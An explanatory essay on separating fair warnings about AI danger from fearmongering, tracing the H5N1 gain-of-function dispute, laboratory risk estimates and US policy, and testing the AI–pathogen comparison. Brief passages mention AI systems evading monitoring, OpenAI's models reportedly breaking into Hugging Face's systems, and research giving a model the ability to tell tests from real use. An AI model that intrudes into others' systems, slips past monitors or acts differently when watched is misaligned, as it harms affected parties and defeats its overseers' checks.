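# Fearmongering and Fair Warning About AI Danger, and the Comparison with Hazardous Biological Research

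## What separates a fair warning from fearmongering

In September 2026 a long-running argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) became a political fight in the United States. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could threaten humanity, and scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed that claim, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). The heads of both companies then called for slower development. President Donald Trump called the danger a hoax, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that there was too much alarm, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Others suspected a coordinated campaign or a sales pitch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that critics hear "hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when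 companies warn of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed AI up.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it in almost the same words. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the frontier moves as models improve. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) records the view that the term "frontier AI" is itself hype, because it draws attention away from existing harms and toward hypothetical ones.

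Both sides of the AI argument borrow from biology. Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, but in this debate the phrase means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. US policy calls this narrower group "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order, applies the label to work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, but only if the work could have significant consequences for society. A July 2026 policy uses a blunter description, given on the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page as research that enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous".

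A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory containment. Level 1 is for biological agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, and Level 4 is for those that pose a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment available. Laboratories choose a level by assessing both the agent and the procedures they plan to carry out on it, according to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on this scheme, grading safeguards according to what a model can do.

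Framing is presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out. The communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, says the purpose of this selection is to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what to do. Nobody can describe a danger without some framing, so framing alone does not show that a speaker is fearmongering.

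Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and about five occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that probability.

### Two questions

A fair warning is one whose content and stated confidence fit the evidence and which leaves the audience able to judge it. Fearmongering is raising fear beyond what the speaker's evidence supports, or in a way that bypasses the audience's judgement. So there are two things to ask. Does the claim fit the speaker's evidence? And does the presentation help the audience judge it? A frightening message that fails on either count is fearmongering. (A message so dull and technical that nobody can follow it also fails to help, but that is just a bad warning.)

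*Democratic Alarmism*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in *Constellations*, treats alarmism and fearmongering as the same thing and lists ways a warning can go beyond the evidence. A speaker can exaggerate how severe, how near or how probable a threat is. For example, a speaker might exaggerate severity by telling the public that a virus kills 5 percent of patients while believing the figure is nearer 1 percent. Speakers often exaggerate probability by describing the worst case without mentioning how likely the milder ones are. The same exaggerations can occur in warnings about AI, where "could do great damage this century" easily becomes "will kill everyone this decade".

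The paper measures exaggeration against what the speaker believes, which makes fearmongering a form of deceit. That is too lenient, and evidence is a better standard, because people who have frightened themselves can sincerely believe far more than their evidence supports and mislead their listeners just as much.

The question about presentation is harder, because fear does not always impair judgement. *Inducing Fear* (Harbin, 2020) cites experiments in which fear made people fixate on possible catastrophes, and others in which it made them process information more carefully. *Democratic Alarmism* summarises the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that a person can repeat the odds of a disease correctly and still not grasp how grave it is, and that some fear may be part of understanding a serious risk.

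Whether a warning is fair therefore depends on what it gives people to assess and act on. Innocenti (2011), in *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals*, reviews two earlier standards for fear appeals, which are messages that urge people to act to avoid something frightening. Michael Pfau asks whether the speaker presents the danger as avoidable and opens a discussion of possible responses. Douglas Walton treats the appeal as practical reasoning and supplies questions for the listener to ask, such as whether there is a better way to avoid the bad outcome. Innocenti objects that Pfau's standard depends on the speaker's private intentions, and looks instead at what a listener can check, namely whether speakers openly state a harm, present their grounds and knowingly expose themselves to the charge of fearmongering.

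Warnings about AI can be especially hard for outsiders to check. Axios pointed out that the large laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later ones. An insider's claim may be fully supported by evidence that outsiders can't see, so they have only the insider's word to judge it by. Publishing the evidence or letting independent testers examine it would solve this problem.

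### Four invented cases

A testing team measures a new model's uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Novices break into a practice network in four of twenty attempts with the model and one of twenty without it. The team estimates a 10 percent chance that such users will carry out a serious attack within a year, publishes the trials and lists the reasons it might be wrong. No such attack happens that year. The warning was a false alarm, meaning that the event it warned of did not happen, but it was still a fair warning.

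An auditor reports that a company's monitoring software misses most rule-breaking by its AI systems, and posts the logs so that others can check. A student later finds that faulty recording equipment had corrupted the logs, which the auditor had no reason to suspect. The warning was fair even though the claim was false, and the error came to light because the auditor had posted the logs.

A columnist who has seen one film about AI and read no research predicts that an AI system will shut down a hospital before Christmas, and in December one does. The prediction was true, but the columnist had no grounds for it, so readers who trust the columnist's next prediction because this one came true are making a mistake.

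Suppose a campaign group has solid data showing that a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in about one conversation in ten thousand. Its advertisement shows a small coffin and the line "It gives advice that kills," with no rate, no source and nothing about what a parent could do. The group could defend every word in court, but the advertisement is still fearmongering because the group withholds what a parent would need to decide how worried to be.

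### Motive, tone and outcome

People usually judge warnings by quicker signs than these, most often by the speaker's motive. *Democratic Alarmism* separates malign alarmism, which serves the speaker's power, from benign alarmism, which inflates a risk to protect the public. It concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because speakers deceive themselves. Knowing the motive would also reveal little about whether a warning is justified, since a company may have data to support a frightening claim it profits from, and a selfless campaigner may have none.

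Some serious writers defend well-meant exaggeration. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people neglect probability, overreacting to a vivid, unlikely horror such as a plane crash and underreacting to a distant, likely one such as disease from poor diet. Accurate figures may therefore leave them less afraid than they should be, and a government might properly show them dramatic images of harm. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would let a politician who wants people to evacuate call an approaching hurricane a "monster storm". These are good arguments for vividness but weaker ones for misstating the risk, because a politician can say "monster storm" and also give the forecast. *Democratic Alarmism* raises two further difficulties that apply directly to AI. People disagree about which risks are serious enough to justify exaggeration, and a threat to everyone's life tends to displace every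 other concern, which leaves the public with only one option that looks reasonable. A warning of extinction can hardly be moderate in content, so whoever gives one has more reason to state the odds, the milder possibilities and more than one response.

Tone doesn't reliably separate fair warning from fearmongering either. The climate scientist Michael Mann, quoted in Plough's *How to Be a Climate Change Activist*, says that good scientists are not alarmists, although their message is alarming. Innocenti finds the same problem in the Virginia debates over ratifying the US Constitution, where Patrick Henry talked of officials "sucking your blood" and opponents accused him of declaiming instead of reasoning. Innocenti argues that intense language can be reasonable, and that it exposes speakers to more criticism, which gives them more reason to answer for their claims. A speaker can also exaggerate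 wildly in a calm voice, and probably gets less scrutiny for it.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a warning was fair. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong, but a correct 5 percent warning is followed by no wolf nineteen times in twenty. Suppose the villagers want to know whether the true chance is 5 percent a night or 1 percent. A quiet night has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so it barely favours the lower figure. Sixty quiet nights in a row are about twelve times as likely at 1 percent as at 5 percent, so by then the villagers have good reason to complain. Outcomes can test a long run of warnings, but human extinction does not offer one.

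*A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) discusses the view that fear is fitting when something is dangerous, and that danger is a probability of harm to something of value. On that view, a danger can be real even if no harm occurs. A successful warning also removes evidence that it was justified, because it prevents the harm. The sociologist Anthony Giddens gave the example of AIDS, where governments whose campaigns helped contain the epidemic were later accused of scaremongering.

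Judging warnings by their outcome also discourages people from giving them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, who were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected to be blamed for alarmism and wasted resources if nothing happened.

### False reassurance

False reassurance is the opposite fault and deserves the same treatment. It lowers fear further than the speaker's evidence supports, or in a way that bypasses the audience's judgement. Tobacco companies are the standard example. *Democratic Alarmism* notes that they played down the risks of smoking by appealing to people's desire for freedom and beauty. A less obvious example is a company announcing that it has "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in its model, which is true but uninformative if the company has never run a test that could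 find one.

The critics of September 2026 therefore also need to support their claims. If they call a risk overblown, listeners may ask how small they think it is, and on what grounds. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks and other podcast hosts called the alarm manufactured, speaking of a "psyop". That is a factual claim about coordination that needs its own evidence, and proving it would not settle how large the danger is. Scientific restraint can also mislead. The philosopher Desmonda Lawrence, writing about global warming, suggests that such caution could be a vice when the likely harm is great and human-made.

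### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman observed in *Risk Communication* (1987) that ranking environmental risks by deaths produces a very different list from ranking them by public alarm. In a later summary, he put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that harm accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in concern.

Sandman's remedy was to redefine risk as the sum of hazard and outrage. Hazard is what experts mean by risk, the expected number of deaths a year. Outrage is everything else that makes a risk unacceptable to people, including whether they chose it or control it, whether it is fair, familiar or dreaded, and whether the people in charge seem honest. Suppose one hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, and another has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within the decade. Both have an expected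 toll of 50 deaths a year, yet the public will probably accept the first and certainly not the second. Sandman insists that such reactions are part of what people mean by risk, not a distortion of it.

Sandman's *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991) lists outrage factors in "safe" and "risky" pairs, and frontier AI falls on the risky side of most of them. It is industrial, exotic and potentially catastrophic, other people control it, and many of those affected never agreed to it. We should therefore expect loud public alarm about AI whether the hazard is large or small. That makes the loudness poor evidence for the warners, and equally poor evidence for critics who call it hysteria.

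The scheme takes the size of the hazard as roughly known, but in the AI case that size is in dispute, and there is no annual death rate for an event that has never happened. The scheme also ignores the strength of the evidence, so it treats a figure based on decades of records the same as one based on a guess. Because it counts only expected deaths as hazard, whatever makes losing everyone at once especially bad counts as outrage.

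The largest gap in Sandman's formula, risk = hazard + outrage, is that it explains why people react as they do but doesn't show whether the person alarming or calming them has the facts right. Sandman (1991), in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, says that risk communicators nurture outrage when hazard is high and reduce it when hazard is low. Somebody has to decide whether the hazard is high or low, and that may be a paying client. AIHA's *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* quotes Sandman on helping clients arouse more outrage when people are apathetic. Sandman does urge honesty, and he complains of managers who want help calming the public about hazards that really are serious.

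To tell a fair warning from fearmongering, a listener needs more specific checks, and they work best in a set order. The first is the comparison, because likening an AI company to a pathogen laboratory determines which facts will seem relevant. The second is the evidence for the danger. The third is the stated probability, which nobody can assess before knowing what it rests on. The last is the speaker's interests, which are a reason to check the other three more carefully. A listener who starts with them may never examine the claim.

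## The dispute over gain-of-function research on viruses

People who liken AI companies to pathogen laboratories are usually thinking of a dispute that scientists and officials have had since 2011 over whether anyone should make a dangerous virus more contagious to learn how to stop it. Both sides included well-qualified people, who at one point used the same accident records to produce risk estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

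### From the ferret experiments to the 2017 rules

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that a team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among ferrets, a common model for how flu passes between humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different ferret experiment, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

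The first argument was over whether to publish the two papers in full. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish them without the details that could help someone misuse the research. In March 2012 it backed full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication, and that the country had no general policy on creating pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

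In January 2012, the lead researchers and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wrote the terms themselves, and they alone decided when to resume. They extended the moratorium, then declared it over after a year.

In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set conditions for funding such work. The condition Epstein considers most important, and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, is that nobody should build a pathogen that nature would be unlikely to produce. Research on such a pathogen would protect almost no one, because the disease could hardly arise unless the pathogen escaped from the laboratory that made it.

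In 2014, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed to be inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered virus, but they happened at institutions that should have had the best safety procedures in the country. That October, the White House paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

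HHS ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review for projects expected to create a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Over the next seven years, reviewers looked at four projects. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and turned one down. Four is a strangely small number, given that 63 of 361 respondents in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of these respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the work never reached the reviewers.

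### The case for the research and the case against it

Defenders of the research most often cite its value for surveillance. Many flu viruses circulate in birds, and health agencies can't prepare for all of them. If scientists know which genetic changes help a virus spread between mammals, agencies can look for those changes in samples from birds and patients. Two leading critics, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, acknowledge in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has sent teams to Cambodia because of such findings. The same information could help governments choose which strains to make vaccines against before a pandemic begins.

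The research also produces basic knowledge. The ferret studies showed that a few mutations could make H5N1 transmissible in a mammal, at a time when some flu experts doubted that it was a major pandemic threat. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, accept that nobody could have proved this without making the virus. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, argues that the next flu pandemic is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, because natural ones came about every 30 years over the last century. That is probably right, but it supports the research only if the research makes natural pandemics easier to prevent or survive.

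Opponents of the research argue that a worker could catch an enhanced virus and pass it on before anyone noticed, or that someone could steal the virus or recreate it from a published paper. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, invoke the Nuremberg Code, under which researchers may put lives at risk only for benefits that outweigh the risk and that safer methods can't supply. The code concerns experiments on human subjects, but the victims of a pandemic would not even have a subject's option of refusing to take part.

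Critics also think the benefits are small. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the research should be compared with other flu research the same money could fund, since that work might produce surprises too. They doubt the surveillance argument because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. One mutation experts had learned to watch for appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic flu without making the virus more severe or more transmissible. Nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before it caused a pandemic, and some governments were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret studies. The smaller the benefits, the less risk it takes to outweigh them, so this argument matters even if accidents are much rarer than the critics fear.

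### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby began with infections among staff at US laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents. Biosafety level 3 laboratories had four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years from 2004 to 2010, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. In models, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a global spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. The same calculation using a second set of records, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gave a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

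They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of humanity, and they assumed that an engineered strain would kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. With a world population of 7 billion, that gives roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The editorial printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match its own factors.) Multiplying the corrected range by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of about 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

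Fouchier answered six weeks later that these figures applied to ordinary laboratories. At Erasmus, staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and were vaccinated against H5N1. They would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after any exposure. Fouchier gave each precaution a number and multiplied the numbers. The table shows the two calculations for one laboratory with ten workers.

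| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker catches an infection | 0.2% | under 0.014% | 14 times |
| Better containment and training | no adjustment | × 0.1 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | no adjustment | × 0.35 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | × 0.2 | 5 times |
| Chance that the infection spreads widely | 5–60% | 5–60% before adjustments | none |
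| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | no adjustment | ÷ 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | ÷ 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | no adjustment | ÷ 2 | 2 times |
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 0.01–0.1% | at most 3 in 100 billion | 40 million times |

Fouchier's result is an escape with onward spread less than once in 33 billion years, several times the age of the Earth.

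Two of the adjustments come from vaccine and drug trials, and together they explain a factor of only 14. The choice of starting rate explains another factor of 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from judgements about containment, virus shedding, quarantine and transmissibility. Fouchier acknowledges that the tenfold gain from better containment is an assumption.

The starting rates differ because none of the reported infections involved a virus. Fouchier therefore counted "less than one" viral infection in 70,000 person-years. But zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15 percent, by a standard statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite in their reply. That is nearly the rate they had originally used.

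A larger problem is that the multiplication assumes each safeguard would work equally well whether or not the others had failed. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed until the worker has spent several days at home, quarantine and drugs cannot reduce the total risk by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three CDC accidents in which staff took material out of a high-containment laboratory in the false belief that it was harmless, or free of dangerous flu, so precautions at the original laboratory could not protect the people who received it. They also argue that the 0.2 percent rate already reflects vaccination and treatment at many laboratories, so Fouchier counted those protections twice. And they argue that a treated worker would probably be five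 to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times, as Fouchier had assumed.

Their own estimate has weaknesses too. It applies infection rates from average laboratories working with other pathogens to flu research in unusually careful ones. It also assumes that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread in humans like an ordinary pandemic strain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the 11 infections reported from US laboratories of all grades between 2004 and 2010 passed to a second person. But Lipsitch and Inglesby presented their estimate as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high or too low, whereas Fouchier called his adjustments "conservative". A laboratory like the one at Erasmus is probably safer than the critics' average, but nothing in the data supports the falsely reassuring figure of once in 33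 billion years.

A later analysis was much closer to the critics' position. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, working for the US government, estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in this kind of research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic. The study was careful, but its highest estimate was still fifty times its lowest.

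If ferrets are a poor guide to humans, as Fouchier argues, the research is somewhat safer but also much less useful. The purpose of the studies was to learn what might happen in humans, and in 2011 Fouchier had called the new virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Inglesby work through an example in which only a quarter of the ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people. The risk falls to a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, but health agencies that rely on the results would pursue the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

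### What "gain of function" means

In its broad sense, "gain of function" covers both a flu strain altered to grow well in a vaccine factory and a bird flu virus altered to spread through the air. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause but disliked the term "gain of function", because it could mislead people about how much research they objected to.

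Officials have tried several replacements for the term "gain-of-function research". In 2016 the biosecurity board proposed "gain-of-function research of concern", and the 2017 rules used "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Many people misread the latter as meaning viruses that could already cause a pandemic before being enhanced, but under the rules only the virus's properties after enhancement mattered.

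The ambiguity did the most damage after Covid appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that it was not. Epstein shows that they were using different definitions. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, which the Wuhan work had done, while Fauci meant research that needed review under the 2017 rules, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan project didn't need it.

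The term "gain-of-function" is vague, which is convenient for both sides. Critics can use it to make routine laboratory work sound like the creation of a plague, and officials can answer questions about a worrying experiment with a technical definition that few listeners know. *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries* argues that politicians now win votes by suppressing all "so-called gain-of-function research", but it also blames microbiologists for resisting oversight of work that only a few laboratories do.

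### Covid's origin

Many virologists think the Covid virus came from bats, infected another animal and reached people at a live-animal market. Others suspect it came from the Wuhan institute, which had studied and engineered some of the virus's closest known relatives. NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus, but that does not rule out an accident with another virus. Five years after the pandemic began, Epstein found no definitive evidence for either explanation.

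Each camp accuses the other of damaging science. In *Virology under the Microscope*, a large group of virologists blame "a small but vocal group" for mixing reasonable questions about safety with uncertainty about Covid, and so encouraging ill-informed attacks on their field. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a reply, argues that scientists lost public trust by dismissing the possibility of a laboratory accident too early and then denying that they had done so.

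The claim that the virus came from a laboratory is also separate from the claim that it came from gain-of-function research. A researcher might have caught a natural virus while collecting samples from bats. Proof of that would be a strong reason to improve safety in fieldwork, but it would not show how dangerous it is to enhance viruses. Proof that the virus came from a market would not show that enhancement is safe, either.

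### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

A stricter review policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The White House text required officials to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Part of its justification was that Covid had "revealed the risk of such practices", which assumes that the pandemic came from such research, though its origin remains unsettled.

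Enforcement went badly at first. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments, and even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public (Reason, 2025). The order had given officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its definition of such research is close to the one in the 2025 order, but it also covers projects that only carry a substantial risk of a listed outcome. The seven outcomes include greater harm or transmissibility, resistance to vaccines or drugs, and the recreation of an extinct pathogen. The policy's example of a consequence for society is a surge of patients that overwhelms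 hospitals. Earlier rules called for judging whether a dangerous project's benefits justified its risks, and the ban was meant to end that practice. But a footnote says that officials should weigh a project's value for medical countermeasures against its possible harms, so similar judgments will probably continue when officials decide whether a project meets the definition.

A single independent body reviews research that might produce one of the outcomes, and an agency can fund the work only if the body finds that it does not meet the definition. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals qualify, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Anyone who unexpectedly creates a banned pathogen must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

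Some researchers had objected to earlier rules of this type, arguing that nobody knows what an experiment will produce before doing it. The new policy addresses this by relying on what experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. This is sensible, although two honest experts could still disagree about a given virus.

The ban has large gaps. Stopping privately funded work would take new legislation, according to the U.S. Government text. The ban also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. People are already trying to use AI for work in this area. Two of the five cases of potential weapons-related misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved gain-of-function research, according to *How AI makes biological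 research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that infectious disease experts warned the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

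### What the public thinks

In a May 2026 poll of 1,060 likely voters, Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026) found that 15 percent were very familiar with gain-of-function research and 55 percent were not very or not at all familiar with it. The pollster then described it as making a virus "more transmissible and/or pathogenic for humans", which leaves out all the routine work. Because so many people are new to the subject, their answers to any question about a ban would depend heavily on how the research was described to them.

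There is more polling on Covid's origin. In March 2020, 29 percent of Americans thought someone had created the virus in a laboratory and 43 percent thought it had come about naturally, according to Pew Research Center's *Nearly three-in-ten Americans believe COVID-19 was made in a lab*. A later YouGov poll found that 66 percent believed the virus definitely or probably began in a Chinese laboratory, as the advocacy group America's New Majority Project reported in *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*. The 29 and 66 percent figures aren't comparable, because someone who suspects that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory would count only toward the second. The group expects such beliefs to increase support for a ban. They may, but these figures don't measure that support.

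Pollsters usually ask about trust in scientists in general and seldom about virologists. The share of Americans with high trust in scientists fell from 58 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025, according to Rutgers' *Americans Largely Disapprove of Attacks on Science and Medicine, Survey Finds*. Vaccine scientists are perhaps the closest group to virologists, and people trust them about as much as other scientists. Roughly seven in ten people have at least moderate trust in them, according to a poll covered by Scientific American.

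*Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey of seven European countries, found that people who believed the virus was released deliberately had less than half the odds of trusting scientists. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the belief reduces trust or distrustful people are more likely to believe it. An opinion piece from the Pulitzer Center favours the second explanation and traces the distrust to the unresolved quarrel over bird flu.

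### Questions still open

The ban determined what the US government will fund, but it did not resolve the factual disputes. The accident rate is still uncertain, partly because many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their staff for unnoticed infections. Even the number of laboratories is unknown. The United States had 1,362 at biosafety level 3 in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, but there was no official worldwide count.

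Nobody has shown that the ferret studies led to a better decision about a real outbreak. The CDC acted on their results, but Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that no one knows whether the strains it singled out were more dangerous than the rest. Finding out would require a reliable method for predicting which animal viruses will cause pandemics. Developing such a method was a main purpose of the research.

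## Testing a comparison between AI development and pathogen research

A person who compares AI development to research on dangerous viruses may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Arguments about the comparison often go wrong because one side defends one claim while the other attacks a different one.

### What people mean by the comparison

The simplest claim is that AI could do as much harm as a pandemic. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading researchers in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". The statement mentions pandemics, which can start in nature, but not laboratories. People could sign it without believing that AI spreads like a virus or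 that AI companies should follow laboratory rules. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also used pandemics to argue that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI, since the public had paid no attention to pandemics before Covid.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had used virus research as a precedent. This open letter, which has more than 31,000 signatures, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society," the signatories wrote, and a note gave four examples: human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research and eugenics. (Eugenics is an odd choice, since it was more a political programme than a technology, and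 few people are waiting for it to resume.)

Some people in AI safety worry that their own field creates hazards to study them. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post, asks whether anyone should deliberately give an AI system an ability that no sane person wants it to have, such as knowing whether it is in a test or in the real world. Researchers need such a system to check that their methods for detecting the ability work, but building it means creating the thing they were afraid of. One commenter pointed out that biologists in the gain-of-function debate don't count giving a bacterium the ability to make insulin as gain-of-function research, so AI researchers would first have to decide which abilities are dangerous. Another commenter said that all technological development is gain-of-function research on matter.

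Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, also claimed in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that AI has already had its own "lab leaks" and that the public should not have to rely on "the goodwill of Silicon Valley" for its safety. His main example of a leak was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He wanted the government to make companies report AI accidents, to extend its oversight to systems that companies use only internally, and to seek an agreement with China on the pace of development. But he rejected a ban like the one on gain-of-function research as too extreme.

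The claim that AI helps people do dangerous biology is a literal claim about cause and effect, and it could be true even if AI had nothing in common with a virus. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described cases in which researchers had used the company's Claude model for work on viruses. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that a virologist at Scripps Research dismissed many of the examples as basic research with scary names, and that a synthetic biologist at Stanford thought the effect on biosecurity was modest so far. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also finds that the most catastrophic of these warnings rest on limited evidence. Researchers can make progress on this question by measuring uplift rather than by drawing analogies. But this claim and the comparison between AI development and pathogen research both use the words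 "gain of function", so a listener can easily mistake a warning about AI-designed viruses for a reason to treat AI companies like virology laboratories.

### A test in four steps

The first step in testing the comparison is to name the feature that the two fields are supposed to share. It should be specific enough to check, such as "the people who decide whether the work is safe also gain from going ahead with it." "Dangerous" is too vague, since it also describes chainsaws.

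The next step is to ask whether the conclusion depends on that feature. Borelli writes as if gain-of-function research caused the Covid pandemic, whose origin is still unsettled. The case for reporting AI accidents doesn't depend on that claim, because US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in 2014, and those accidents are reason enough to want reports from anyone who handles something hazardous.

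The next step is to list the differences and keep those that would break the inference. A virus carries genes and an AI model consists of numbers, a difference that is important to a vaccine maker but irrelevant to someone deciding whether companies should report accidents. Some differences strengthen an argument. If AI turns out to be harder to contain than a virus, the case that AI companies need at least the precautions of a virology laboratory is stronger than the comparison alone would make it.

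A final test is to try a rival comparison that fits about as well. If it leads to the opposite conclusion, the first comparison gave little support to its own. The argument can probably be made without either comparison if both lead to the same conclusion.

| Claim | What both fields must share | Difference that could break it | Rival comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do as much harm as a pandemic | A believable route to mass death | Pandemics have a historical rate, and AI catastrophes have none | Nuclear war |
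| Society can pause AI | Someone with the power to stop the work | The US government was paying for the virus research it paused | Attempts to control nuclear weapons |
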